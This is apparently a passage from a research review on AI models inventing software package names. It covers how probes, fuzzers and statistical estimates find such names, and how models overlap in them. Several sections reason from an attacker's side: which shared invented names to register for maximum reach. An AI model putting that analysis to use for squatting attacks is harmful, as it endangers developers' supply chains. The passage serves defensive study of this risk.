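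Reusing old questions may also make the rates too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them. Churilov added no new questions to test this.

### Checking whether a name exists

The table above comes from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, dated November 2026. For the earlier versions, Churilov looked names up in the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues had published. Articles that give a range of 4.62 to 6.10 percent, or 127 names invented by all five models, use figures Churilov has since withdrawn. For the new version, Churilov wrote down the rules before querying any registry, then checked every name again on the live registries. The recheck removed 1,592 mentions, a fifth of the total, and left 6,363.

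| Why Churilov removed the name | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 906 |
| Name that no registry would accept | 305 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 299 |
| Status remained unclear | 75 |
| Spelling variants and other reasons | 7 |

The largest group consists of import names such as "PIL", the problem that Spracklen and colleagues had tried to avoid. Churilov no longer counts a name if it appeared only in import lines and if a published table of about 1,157 import names links it to an existing package. A name that appeared even once in an install command still counts, because the command would install whatever is registered under exactly that name.

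The table of import names is incomplete, and Churilov says that rarer mismatches still count as inventions. Any that remain are all on the Python side, so they could inflate the gap between Python and JavaScript. All five models do worse on Python, the reverse of the 2024 result. The correction removed only the mismatches in the table, so the gap could still be partly an artifact of import names, though Churilov argues that it isn't because it survived the correction. The remaining mismatches probably don't explain the whole gap, which is two to three and a half percentage points of mentions.

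JavaScript has a smaller problem of the same kind, which the new rule does not cover. Some Ember modules, such as "@ember/service", look like separate packages but have no npm entries of their own. Schipper points out that a model that imports one is writing correct code, but Churilov still counts four such names, with 148 mentions, as inventions. An install command for one of them would fail, but no outsider can register the name because the prefix belongs to the Ember organisation.

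The second group is strings that PyPI or npm would reject under their naming rules, for instance because they contain a space or a line break. No attacker could register them. They made up 169 of the 459 mentions removed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 7 of the 208 for GPT-5.4-mini, so leaving them in would have distorted the comparison between models.

The 299 mentions in the third group come from stale lists, which wrongly count a package as invented if it was published after the list was made but before the model named it. Querying the live registry fixes that but misses invented names that someone has since registered, so Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. Of the 2,282 different invented names in the final count, 25 had a package by November, and a plain lookup would have missed them.

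A request can also fail when the package exists. Churilov queried each registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, counted a name as absent only if all the responses agreed, and recorded anything else, such as a timeout, as unknown. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of install commands for the language Go, counted a package as invented if its web address could not be reached. Under this test, a real package would count as invented if its address was down for an hour or blocked automated requests.

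Lists can also leave out things that were never meant to be in a registry. Python's standard library comes with the language and includes modules such as "os", "math" and "json". If a model lists these modules as requirements, their names will fail a lookup on PyPI. When Djire and colleagues added the standard libraries to their lists, the measured rates for Python fell by up to 7.6 points at ordinary settings and up to 9.4 points in the worst case. They tested eight small open models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the 9.4-point figure can't be used to correct the 2024 results. Churilov found no standard-library names among the candidates, so the size of this error depends on how a probe collects its names.

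Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because attackers might already have registered some invented names, which would then have been on the list. Such registrations would lower the measured rates, but standard-library modules missing from the list would raise them, and the paper does not estimate by how much.

Zheng and colleagues put the most work into their list. They started from all the names on crates.io, the Rust registry, then added the five standard library crates and the Rust compiler's crates. They also searched the source repositories of the registered crates to catch alternative names used in code.

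### Real packages that are the wrong ones

Even a perfect list shows only whether a package exists. A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python needs "tabula-py". A model may recommend "tabula", which is also on PyPI. Schipper looked it up on September 2, 2026, and found a tool for formatting text tables, last updated in November 2012. The installation succeeds, but the program then fails because both packages use the module name "tabula". tabula-py's *FAQ* includes the fix, which is to remove "tabula" and install "tabula-py".

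By the definition used so far, "tabula" is not an invented name, since the package existed when the model named it. The recommendation is still a hallucination, because the model states as fact that this package will do the job. Schipper found the same pattern with three other names. The "haystack" package on PyPI searches for data structures in a program's memory, while people who build applications on language models want "haystack-ai". The "faiss" package has had a single release, in 2019, and the maintained one is "faiss-cpu". "pil" is a long-dormant relative of Pillow.

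So a registry lookup doesn't always show whether a name is an error. The name "tabula" is registered but wrong. Import lines can correctly use "@ember/service" and "json", which are not registered. Names of private software can also be correct without being registered. Schipper's transcripts contained 34 different package names, and the only one missing from the registries was a tool that Schipper had written and never published.

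Estimates of how often models recommend a real but wrong package are much less certain than estimates of how often they invent one. The commonly cited figure comes from Raj and Sahu, who say that half of the hallucinations they flagged were already registered on PyPI. Their detector first looks up each name. If the name exists, a classifier judges whether the package looks suspicious from its name and its PyPI record. Across 385 runs, the detector examined 823 names and flagged 179, of which 90 existed. Those 90 are 50 percent of the flagged names and 11 percent of all names examined.

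Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often a user would get the wrong package. Raj and Sahu did not check the 90 flags by hand, and they say so. Of the 90, 36 fell on "pil" and 18 more on "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage", all of which are also the names under which code imports well-known packages. The extractor reads import lines as well as install commands, and the results do not separate the two. Wherever "pil" came from an import line, the model's code was correct. The detector's own table of import names could not help, because it applies only to names that are missing from PyPI, and "pil" is there. (Raj and Sahu did this on purpose, so that an attacker could not get past the classifier by registering an import name.)

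The classifier is also crude, with more than 80 percent of its signal coming from the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link. PyPI's public interface usually reports no maintainers, so small but genuine packages tend to look suspicious. Because of this, and because a third of the prompts were written as bait, the 11 percent figure is probably far too high for ordinary requests. But the classifier ignores the task, so it would pass a reputable package recommended for the wrong job.

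Djire and colleagues tried to measure suitability directly. Each of their questions came from the description of a real package. They compared that description with those of all other packages in the same language, using a model that turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. The original package and its nearest neighbours formed the set of suitable answers. An answer's score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of the packages it names that are in the set, and R is recall, the share of the set that it names. An answer that names no packages scores zero.

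Without that last rule, a model could reach an error rate of zero by never recommending anything. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* uses a simpler safeguard, also reporting the share of answers with at least one existing package, but that measure would accept "tabula". The score that Djire and colleagues use would probably reject it, because a text formatter's description should not resemble that of a PDF reader. However, their score gives short answers low scores even when they are correct. If the set has ten packages and a model names only the best one, precision is 1, recall is 0.1, and the score is 0.18. A model that names ten packages, five of them in the set, gets 0.5, even if the other five do not exist.

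## Searching for more errors and estimating those not found

The second premise is that a probe can find the errors that repeat. The probes described so far use sampling: they put typical questions to a model and count the invented names in its answers. If the questions resemble what people really ask, the count shows how often people see such names. A search instead uses earlier answers to choose the next question, so it asks more questions where the model has failed. Searches usually find more errors for the same number of questions, but their failure rates do not show how often an ordinary user gets an error. A list of names is enough for an attacker to start with, but a defender also wants to know how much the list leaves out.

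### The yield of different questions

Even in plain sampling, the choice of questions matters. As noted above, the five newer models invented more names for questions written from package descriptions than for Stack Overflow questions. Churilov's breakdown of the mention-level rates shows that topics popular in 2023 also produced more than all-time favourites:

| Source of the questions | All-time favourites | Popular in 2023 |
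|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Descriptions of popular packages | 4.79% | 5.44% |

All five models invented names more often for recent topics. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4-mini, which invented 1.52 percent of the names it gave for the older Stack Overflow questions and 6.28 percent of those it gave for the descriptions of packages popular in 2023. Those packages were about three years old at the time of the test, so the models had probably seen text about them, though perhaps less than about older popular packages.

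Churilov concludes that rates measured only on curated questions are lower bounds on the rates users will see. That holds if real requests look more like the synthetic questions than like Stack Overflow's, but we can't tell from these data whether they do. Churilov's other conclusion, that an attacker who only wants a long list gets more names from synthetic questions, is safer.

### How HFuzzer searches

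Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many varied inputs and watching for failures. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to package recommendations in *HFUZZER*. Their program, HFuzzer, tries to find as many different invented packages as it can in a fixed number of rounds. A tester model writes programming tasks, and the target model, the one under test, answers them.

Before the first round, the tester reads the descriptions of popular Python packages and reduces each description to three phrases, for the thing the package handles, what it does with it, and some further detail. For the package "pre-commit", these are "pre-commit hooks", "managing and maintaining" and "multi-language support". The phrases go into three pools, and each phrase gets a weight.

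1. HFuzzer draws one phrase from each pool, with a probability proportional to its weight. The three phrases usually come from different packages.
2. The tester writes a programming task based on the phrases.
3. The target writes code for the task. In reply to a second question, it gives the commands that install the packages its code uses.
4. HFuzzer looks up the names on PyPI and on Libraries.io, an index that covers many languages. It ignores modules of the standard library. A name that exists nowhere counts as 1 and the name of another language's package as 0.5, and the total divided by the number of packages named is the round's score.
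5. HFuzzer adjusts the weights of the three phrases. If the round produced invented names, the tester also takes new phrases from the task and adds them to the pools.

After a round with invented names, HFuzzer multiplies the weight of each phrase it used by 0.8 + 0.15 × score × (share of the invented names that are new). With a score of 0.5 and only new names, the factor is 0.875. The factor is 0.8 if all the packages were real and 0.6 if the target model named none. Because it never exceeds 0.95, every phrase becomes less likely after use, but the weights of productive phrases shrink most slowly. HFuzzer therefore moves on to other phrases instead of searching ever more closely around one failure, with a mild preference for phrases that recently led to new names.

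Zhao and colleagues tried nine models in both roles, giving 81 pairs, and ran each pair for 1,000 rounds starting from 100 packages. For comparison, they adapted an earlier mutation-based fuzzer, which rewrites existing tasks instead of building new ones from phrases. HFuzzer found on average 2.60 times as many different invented packages as the adapted fuzzer. When they repeated the runs three times on three of the targets, the average was 3.02 times, and the difference was statistically significant for most pairs.

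For the stronger models, these ratios are based on very small numbers. With GPT-4o as the target, HFuzzer's 1,000 rounds found between zero and five invented packages, depending on the tester, and the mutation-based fuzzer found between zero and two. Where the mutation-based fuzzer found none, there is no ratio to average. A longer run of 10,000 rounds, starting from 1,000 packages, gives a better picture of GPT-4o. It found 46 invented names, 11 of which belonged to packages in other languages.

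In 34 of the 46 cases, GPT-4o wrote correct code and made its error only when naming the packages to install. For 12 of the names, a comment in its code marked the name as a placeholder or an assumption, but GPT-4o still put the name in the install command. So a probe that checks only the code, or a user who never asks for the install command, would miss most of what HFuzzer found.

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the program to find where the gain comes from. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the two targets that invented the most names, the full version found 2.06 times as many names as a version that wrote tasks straight from package descriptions, 1.39 times as many as one without the weight adjustment, and 1.27 times as many as one that added no new phrases. The variety of the tasks thus matters more than what the program learns from earlier failures. A tester with no guidance did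 very badly because it kept writing the same few tasks.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare HFuzzer with a large set of real questions, so it is unclear whether a search finds more invented package names than sampling does with the same number of questions. Churilov's sampling found 605 different names from Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40,000 questions, a higher yield per question than HFuzzer got from GPT-4o. This comparison is only rough, because the models, languages and counting rules differ.

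In a further test, Zhao and colleagues started the search from 100 packages released after the two weaker targets' training data ended. HFuzzer found more invented names than it had with older packages in all 18 comparisons, about 65 percent more for Llama 3.1 8B and 50 percent more for Mistral 7B. Part of the increase may come from their definition, which counts any package published after the end of a model's training data as invented, even if the model names it correctly. They left such packages out of the main experiment because they think people rarely use models for tasks involving unknown content. That seems doubtful, since a programmer who has just heard of a new tool has good reason to ask about it.

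### Why a search finds more errors

A search does better than chance only if questions similar to one that failed are more likely to fail too. HFuzzer's results show some patterns of this kind. Most of the models tended to build package names from technical terms in the task, especially when a package of that name existed in another language. Llama 3.1 8B often invented names that began like those of Google's cloud packages, mostly when its code already used a related Google module.

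*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) measures how concentrated such failures can be. The paper tests models on specialised formats such as MLIR, a language used inside compilers, and learns simple filters that reject faulty text. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing MLIR, three of the 20 filters caught 51.7 percent of the errors. One of these, which only rejects three operators that don't exist, matched 35 percent by itself. A tester who came across one of those operators would have had good reason to keep asking about the same subject.

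General methods for finding a model's consistent failures go back to at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues had one model write test questions for another. The simplest version still samples questions, but from a model. Later methods also use feedback from the answers, and some look for factual errors.

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents stochastic error ascent, a method for finding, within a fixed budget, the Wikipedia paragraphs on which a model answers the most questions wrongly. Their copy of Wikipedia had 28.8 million paragraphs, too many to test one by one. The search starts with 40 random paragraphs. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each, including rewordings, so that trouble with one awkward phrasing is not mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Any paragraph on which the model gets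 more than half of the answers wrong becomes a source. The program then finds the 50 paragraphs closest in meaning to each source, picks 40 of these at random for the next step, and drops sources that have stopped leading to errors.

In a comparison on about 2,000 questions, the models got 38 percent of the search's questions wrong on average. The average was 30 percent for AutoBencher, an older tool that builds tests from a given topic, with the same number of questions. Song and colleagues also report 40.7 times as many errors as another tool, Automated Capability Discovery, but this figure is less informative because they count failed tasks for that tool and failed paragraphs for their own. The comparison with random choice is more useful. When random paragraphs replaced the similar ones, the cumulative error rate hardly rose from step to step. A full run of 20 steps and 20,000 questions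 cost about $29 to $77 per model.

A search that always moves to the nearest neighbour of its last success may spend the whole budget in one corner. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, therefore aim for as many different recurring patterns of failure as possible. Their program grows a tree of questions with checkable answers, in which each new question derives from an earlier one. Part of the tree branches out to topics that the program has not yet covered, and part makes small changes to a question to see how far a failure extends. To decide which question to build on, the program computes

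E/N + β √(ln M / N)

for each candidate, where N is the number of follow-ups it has tried from that question, E the number that made the model fail, M the number tried from the question one level up, and β a constant. The first term rewards past failures and the second rewards neglect. For example, suppose β is 1 and M is 20. A question with 6 failures in 15 follow-ups scores 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, and one with a single failure in 5 follow-ups scores 0.20 + 0.77 = 0.97. The program continues with the second one, although it has failed less often.

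Huang and colleagues grouped the failures of four models by similarity. The failures from their search formed 10 to 19 clusters per model, while a roughly comparable number from existing benchmarks formed 2 to 6. The grouping is imprecise, though, since the clustering program set aside 32 to 51 percent of the search failures as noise. Song and colleagues trained a small model to predict which paragraphs a larger one would fail on, but its accuracy stayed below 70 percent. Knowing past failures helps to find new ones, but it doesn't predict them well enough to replace testing the model.

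### Why a search cannot give a rate

Let w(x) be the share of users' requests that consist of question x, and e(x) the chance that x produces an invented name. The rate that users experience is the sum of w(x) × e(x) over all questions. In a search for errors, testers deliberately ask more of the questions with a high e(x), so each question has a different share, s(x). If they knew both w and s, they could weight each result by w(x)/s(x) to recover the rate that users experience, a method called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to measure rare outputs by steering a model toward the rare behaviour, sampling from the steered model and correcting for the steering. The correction works there because a model's probabilities can be computed, whereas nobody outside the companies that run the models knows w(x).

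HFuzzer's results show how much a rate can depend on s(x). With Mistral 7B as the target, the generation-level rate ranged from 10.2 to 29.9 percent when only the model that wrote the tasks changed.

The questions can also become unlike anything a person would send. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) mutate questions about images by adding irrelevant context, extra constraints and false claims from supposed authorities. The average prompt length grew from 122 to 2,042. Models gave worse answers to these prompts, which is a fair result for a stress test, but few users write like this.

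Starting from the wrong answer makes the drift worse. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to work backwards from an answer to a prompt that would produce it. They gave it 3,600 targets based on common misconceptions, and within 25 tries per target it got Llama 3.1 8B to support 85 percent of them. But in one published example the prompt was a piece of vampire fiction, and Llama's continuation of it counted as a false belief about vampires. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that optimising for a behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss common ones if it searches the wrong prompts.

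A name found by searching is therefore only a candidate. Some question produces it, but n in the earlier estimate of installations, n × q × a, could be close to zero. To find out whether the name matters, the attacker or defender has to check how often it appears in answers to ordinary questions.

### The chance of missing a name

If a prompt produces a certain name with probability p, the chance of seeing the name at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

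| p | 1 run | 10 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 45% |

Persistent names thus show up almost at once, provided that somebody asks the right question. With a fixed budget, asking many questions once finds more names than asking a few questions many times. Suppose that 2 percent of questions each have their own invented name with a p of 0.9, and another 2 percent each have one with a p of 0.05. Asking 10,000 questions once should find about 180 of the persistent names and 10 of the others. Asking 1,000 questions ten times each, for the same money, should find about 20 persistent names and 8 others.

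But we can't tell the two sorts apart from a single run per question. The obvious remedy is to rerun only the questions that failed, as Spracklen and colleagues did in their experiment with ten reruns. Here that would take another 1,900 runs, about a fifth of the original number.

### Estimating the share of unseen names

Counting can also give an idea of how much a probe has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, used in the birthday example above, does this by using the number of facts seen once to estimate how many are missing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

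If f₁ names occur exactly once among N invented mentions, then about f₁/N of further invented mentions would be names not yet seen. Coverage, the share that would be names the probe has already found, is about 1 − f₁/N.

*Forking* (2026) explains why with a short calculation for a language model's next words. Suppose a name makes up a share r of all the model's invented mentions. The chance that it occurs exactly once in N independent mentions is N × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all names gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by N leaves the sum of r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. Each term of that sum is the chance that a name is absent from the first N − 1 mentions and then appears in the next. So f₁/N estimates the chance that the next mention is new after N − 1 mentions, rather than after N. With a single mention the estimate is always 100 percent, but with a thousand the difference is negligible.

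Churilov's figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 allow a rough estimate. The model produced 1,098 invented mentions of 605 different names. The largest possible f₁ is 604, if the remaining name accounts for the other 494 mentions. The smallest is 112, if every other name occurred exactly twice, since f₁ + 2 × (605 − f₁) = 1,098. The unseen share is therefore between 112/1,098 and 604/1,098, or 10 to 55 percent, and coverage is between 45 and 90 percent. If half of the names occurred once, which would not be unusual for this kind of data, 28 percent of further invented mentions would be new names.

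The estimate also has sampling error. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz, which puts the true share within 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N) of the estimate with probability at least 1 − γ. For N = 1,098 and 95 percent confidence, that is about 15 percentage points either way. The guarantee holds for every distribution of names, so the typical error is probably smaller.

The assumptions are a bigger worry than the sampling error. The calculation treats mentions as independent draws from one fixed distribution, but Haiku's 1,098 mentions came from about 935 answers, and certain names tend to appear in the same answer. The draws also came from Churilov's mix of questions, half of them synthetic, so the estimate applies to more questions from that mix, not to whatever people ask Haiku at work. When *Forking* applied the estimate to text pooled from many contexts, the result followed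 the right trend but was too low. If the model or temperature changes, the count has to start again.

Spelling variants introduce an error in the other direction. If a probe counts "huggingface-cli" and "huggingface_cli" as two names, though PyPI treats them as one, each may appear once and push f₁ up. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with paraphrases that its software fails to merge, so it treats its estimates of the unseen share as upper bounds. The paper also plots f₁/N as the sample grows. While the curve stays high, more questions will keep turning up new names.

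Search results do not satisfy the assumptions behind these estimates. HFuzzer lowers the weight of every phrase it has used, so its later draws differ from its earlier ones by design. The 46 names it found for GPT-4o therefore don't show how many are left.

A name that occurs only once may still be important. Churilov asked each question once, so a name that Haiku gives every time to one unusual question would also appear just once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from things never seen to things seen fewer than a chosen number of times. A defender who acts only on names that have come up at least, say, three times could use this to estimate what share of the errors would go unaddressed.

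### What the unseen names are worth

The number of unseen names is a separate quantity from their share of mentions. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A common lower bound, due to Anne Chao, is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose that 400 of Haiku's 605 names occurred once and 100 occurred twice, which the totals allow. The model would then have at least 800 names that the probe had not found, more than the 605 it did find. Together, those 800 would account for only about 36 percent of invented mentions. Each would appear on average in about one answer in 80,000, or less often if there are more than 800.

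This makes the second premise easier for an attacker than for a defender. The attacker needs only a few names that many people will see, and any sample finds frequent names first. A name that appeared in one answer in 10,000 across Churilov's mix of questions would have had less than a 2 percent chance of not appearing in Haiku's 39,969 answers. A defender who wants to block every invented name also has to find the rare ones, and each new name takes more questions to find, while blocking it protects fewer people. The exception is an attacker targeting one profession or company, because a name that is rare overall can be common among the people who ask a particular question, and a general probe may not include that question.

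### Forecasting from a small test

A small test may also miss a name because the questions that bring it out are rare. Jones and colleagues developed a way to predict, from a small set of questions, how likely the worst question in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour, which here could be giving a particular invented name. They measure the probability p of that behaviour for each question in the small set. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the forecast uses only the ten largest. It relies on a regularity in how the largest values grow as the number of questions rises.

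Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst question shrinks by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a p of 0.1 percent and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 percent. −ln p has then fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor again gives 3.07 for 10,000 questions, or a p of about 5 percent, and 2.05 for 100,000 questions, or about 13 percent. So even if the name almost never appeared in a test of 1,000 questions, a much more persistent error could be expected among the next 100,000.

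Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information and on multiple-choice questions about undesirable actions, with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of the cases involving dangerous information. The forecasts were more often too high than too low, which is the safer error for a defender. They have not tried it on package names, where a tenfold error could change whether a name seems worth registering.

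Like Good–Turing, the method assumes that the small and large sets come from the same distribution, so it has the same problem of not knowing what people ask. A company that runs a model could draw the small set from its own logs, but an outsider would have to guess. The forecast also needs a behaviour specified beforehand. It can estimate how persistent a known name becomes among a hundred thousand questions, but it cannot identify names that nobody has seen yet.

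## Whether other users and other models get the same errors

A probe usually questions a bare model through an API. The people an attacker hopes to reach word their questions differently and may use another company's model. Many of them work in a product that gives the model a search tool, their project's files and extra instructions. The third premise is that models still invent enough of the same names under these different conditions. Researchers have studied the change of model most closely.

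### How far the models' lists overlap

In 2024, models seemed mostly to make different mistakes from one another. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that 81 percent of the invented names were unique to one model. The 16 included three GPT models, four versions of CodeLlama and three of DeepSeek, even though models in the same family presumably learn from much the same text.

But the 81 percent counts each name once, however often it came up, so it doesn't show what share of the errors people saw also occur in other models. It also depends on the choice of models. Thirteen of the 16 were open models with high error rates, and a weak model that invents thousands of names no other model gives raises the figure.

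Churilov compared the lists of the five newer models in pairs, using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average over the ten pairs is 0.219. The highest score is 0.342, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which have 344 names in common out of the 1,005 that appear on either list.

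These Jaccard overlaps are lower than the share of one model's false names that another model also invents. The DeepSeek and GPT lists contain 1,005 distinct names, 344 of which are on both, so the lists have 1,005 + 344 = 1,349 entries in total, or about 675 each on average. Roughly half of the names on one list are therefore also on the other. If two lists are equally long and their Jaccard overlap is J, the share of each that is also on the other is 2J/(1 + J). For the average overlap of 0.219, that is 36 percent.

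Chance also lowers the overlap, because Churilov asked each model each question only once. Suppose a model gives each of its invented names half the time. The probability that two runs both produce a given name would be 0.25, and the probability that at least one does would be 0.75, so the model's overlap with itself would be only 0.33. If it gave each name nine times out of ten, the overlap would be 0.82. Without a second run of each model, we can't tell how close 0.342 is to the highest possible value.

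Coming from the same company doesn't seem to make two models' lists more alike. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have an overlap of 0.176, almost the lowest of the ten pairs, and Churilov has no explanation for it. *Names Can Hurt* gives only weak evidence that related models invent the same names. When Llama 3.1 8B kept giving suspect names, the program passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed on 71 of 85 requests, or 84 percent. But the two models may have failed with different names, and many of the requests were written as bait, so an unrelated model would probably have failed on them too.

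### The 104 names that all five models invented

All five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the names. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 1,098 mentions of invented names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 1,407, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,625, DeepSeek V3.2 1,251 and GPT-5.4-mini 982, for a total of 6,363. The 104 names account for 2,699 of these.

| Invented by | Different names | Share of names | Mentions | Share of mentions | Mentions per name |
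|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 104 | 4.6% | 2,699 | 42.4% | 26 |
| One to four models | 2,178 | 95.4% | 3,664 | 57.6% | 1.7 |

On average, each of the 104 names came up about once in 7,700 answers, and each of the others about once in 119,000. An attacker who registers one of the 104 can expect to reach about as many people as by registering 15 of the others, and those people would be using models from four different companies. Blocking the 104 names would have covered 42 percent of the invented mentions in this test, and covering the rest would have required blocking another 2,178 names.

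The 104 most frequently invented names would have at least as many mentions as the 104 that all five models invented, but Churilov doesn't report counts for single names. Requiring all five models is also strict, since exactly four of them invented another 128 names. In all, 232 names, a tenth of the total, came from at least four models.

The 42 percent share falls to 40 percent without the four Ember names, which no outsider can register. It is also slightly inflated, because the names were chosen for appearing in every model's answers and then counted in those same answers. Choosing the names from half of the questions and counting them in the other half would be fairer. The figure gives all five models equal weight, whereas an attacker or defender cares about the models that people use most.

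### Why models share errors

Churilov suggests two causes, shared training text and models applying naming rules too broadly, and either would affect every company's models. If either is right, one company's later training can't remove a shared false name from the other companies' models.

Of the 104 names, 88 are Python names, which fits the first explanation. All five models share about 5 percent of the invented Python names and 3 percent of the invented JavaScript names. A Python package's install name can differ from its import name, which could lead every model to the same wrong install command.

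If shared text matters, models should agree less about things too new to appear in much of it. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked four bare models and eight agents for agent skills, which are small bundles of instructions that teach an agent a task. The standard for these skills dates from December 2025, after most of the models were trained. Of the 5,669 different names invented, 410 (7.2 percent) came from more than one of the 12 set-ups. These 410 names made up 15.3 percent of the mentions. Both shares are far below the 42 percent for packages. Part of the difference comes from the questions, though, because two thirds of them each described a different real skill, which left little room for one invented name to come up repeatedly.

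Familiar words seem to make models more likely to produce the same names. Of the invented skill names, 851 are also the names of packages on PyPI or npm, and 126 of these (15 percent) came from more than one set-up, compared with 6 percent of the other 4,818 names. This doesn't prove that the models borrowed the package names, because a short and obvious name is more likely both to be taken on a registry and to be produced by two models.

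Models also agree about made-up concepts. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models invent concepts, write multiple-choice questions about them and mark one of the four options as correct. Other models picked the marked option 54 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. The figure rose to 86 percent when the first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, although the answering model never saw the paragraph. The marked option was often the longest, but this explains only some of the result, and people who tried the questions did much worse than the models. Large models from before ChatGPT could not predict the marked option, while some small recent ones could, even without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. This suggests the agreement comes from something in how newer models are first trained,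 perhaps the text they learn from.

Different models also make the same errors on real questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a larger comparison of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The regression for the 71 models predicts that, when both are wrong, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree 60 percent of the time, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree 74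 percent of the time. If this is also true of package names, better models will invent fewer names, but a larger share of those names will be the same across models.

Newer tests still find strong agreement among models' wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, so taking the most common answer from several models does not reliably remove shared errors.

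Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the effect, since they offer only a few wrong answers, some of them tempting. On open-ended questions, Tan and colleagues found the same persistent error in a second model only about a tenth of the time. Package names seem to fall somewhere in between, because a model can invent almost any string but naming habits limit the plausible choices.

### Other wordings

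None of these studies reworded a question that had produced an invented package name and counted how often the name came back. For the 104 names that all five models share, there is good indirect evidence that different questions produce the same name. Churilov asked each model each question once, and each of these names came up about five times per model. Some answers may mention a name twice, but most of the repeats must come from different questions.

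The wording of the request probably matters more for rarer names. HFuzzer showed that models often build a name from the technical terms in the request, so a user who describes the task in other terms may get another name. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, GLM-4.5 gave four different wrong names for one real skill when only the temperature changed, all plausible paraphrases of what the skill does. An attacker would need to register all four, and perhaps several more.

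A user can also give a model an invented name, for instance one that came from another chatbot. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested requests that mention things that don't exist. Models accepted a nonexistent npm package on 94 percent of prompts and a nonexistent Python package on 63 percent. On ten of the twelve npm prompts, at least 16 models accepted the package. When the flaw was easy to see, as with a misspelled name of a real package, models accepted it on only 14 percent of prompts. So a second model will often fail to warn a user that a plausible name is invented.

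### Assistants with search, project files and instructions

All this evidence on packages comes from bare models, which may poorly represent the assistants people use. An assistant can look up a name before recommending it or reuse names from the project's list of packages, and it follows instructions that the user may never see. Any of these could stop it from giving a false name that the bare model gives every time. Churilov did not test agents and accepts that looking things up could eliminate the errors.

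Web search can make a large difference. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked coding assistants to copy software repositories given only the project's name, so the assistants had to work out the owner. They found that wrong answers from bare models carried over into the assistants. In Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the repository address was right in 93.4 percent of runs where the agent searched the web and wrong in 99.1 percent of runs where it didn't.

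Whether a model searched depended on which model it was and how the request was worded. When told to copy the repository, the Gemini and GPT models nearly always searched, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print the command for copying it, Sonnet searched in 80 percent of runs, Gemini in 10 percent and GPT in none. A small change in wording can therefore determine whether a user gets the error the model makes without searching, and the same change can help users of one model and harm users of another.

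Search helps less when the invented name is an ordinary phrase. In most of their set-ups, Yuan and colleagues gave the models a search tool and told them to check names first, but the models still invented many skills. A search for a phrase that describes a common task returns plenty of results even if nobody has published a skill with that name.

Their data also allow a comparison of the same model on its own and inside agents, all with web search and the same 15,000 requests. The last column is the share of distinct names that were invented, not a mention-level or generation-level rate.

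| Model and product | Requests without a recommendation | Different invented names | Invented share of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 26.6% | 2,982 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 90.9% | 81 | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 52.5% | 363 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenClaw | 56.1% | 1,193 | 25.5% |
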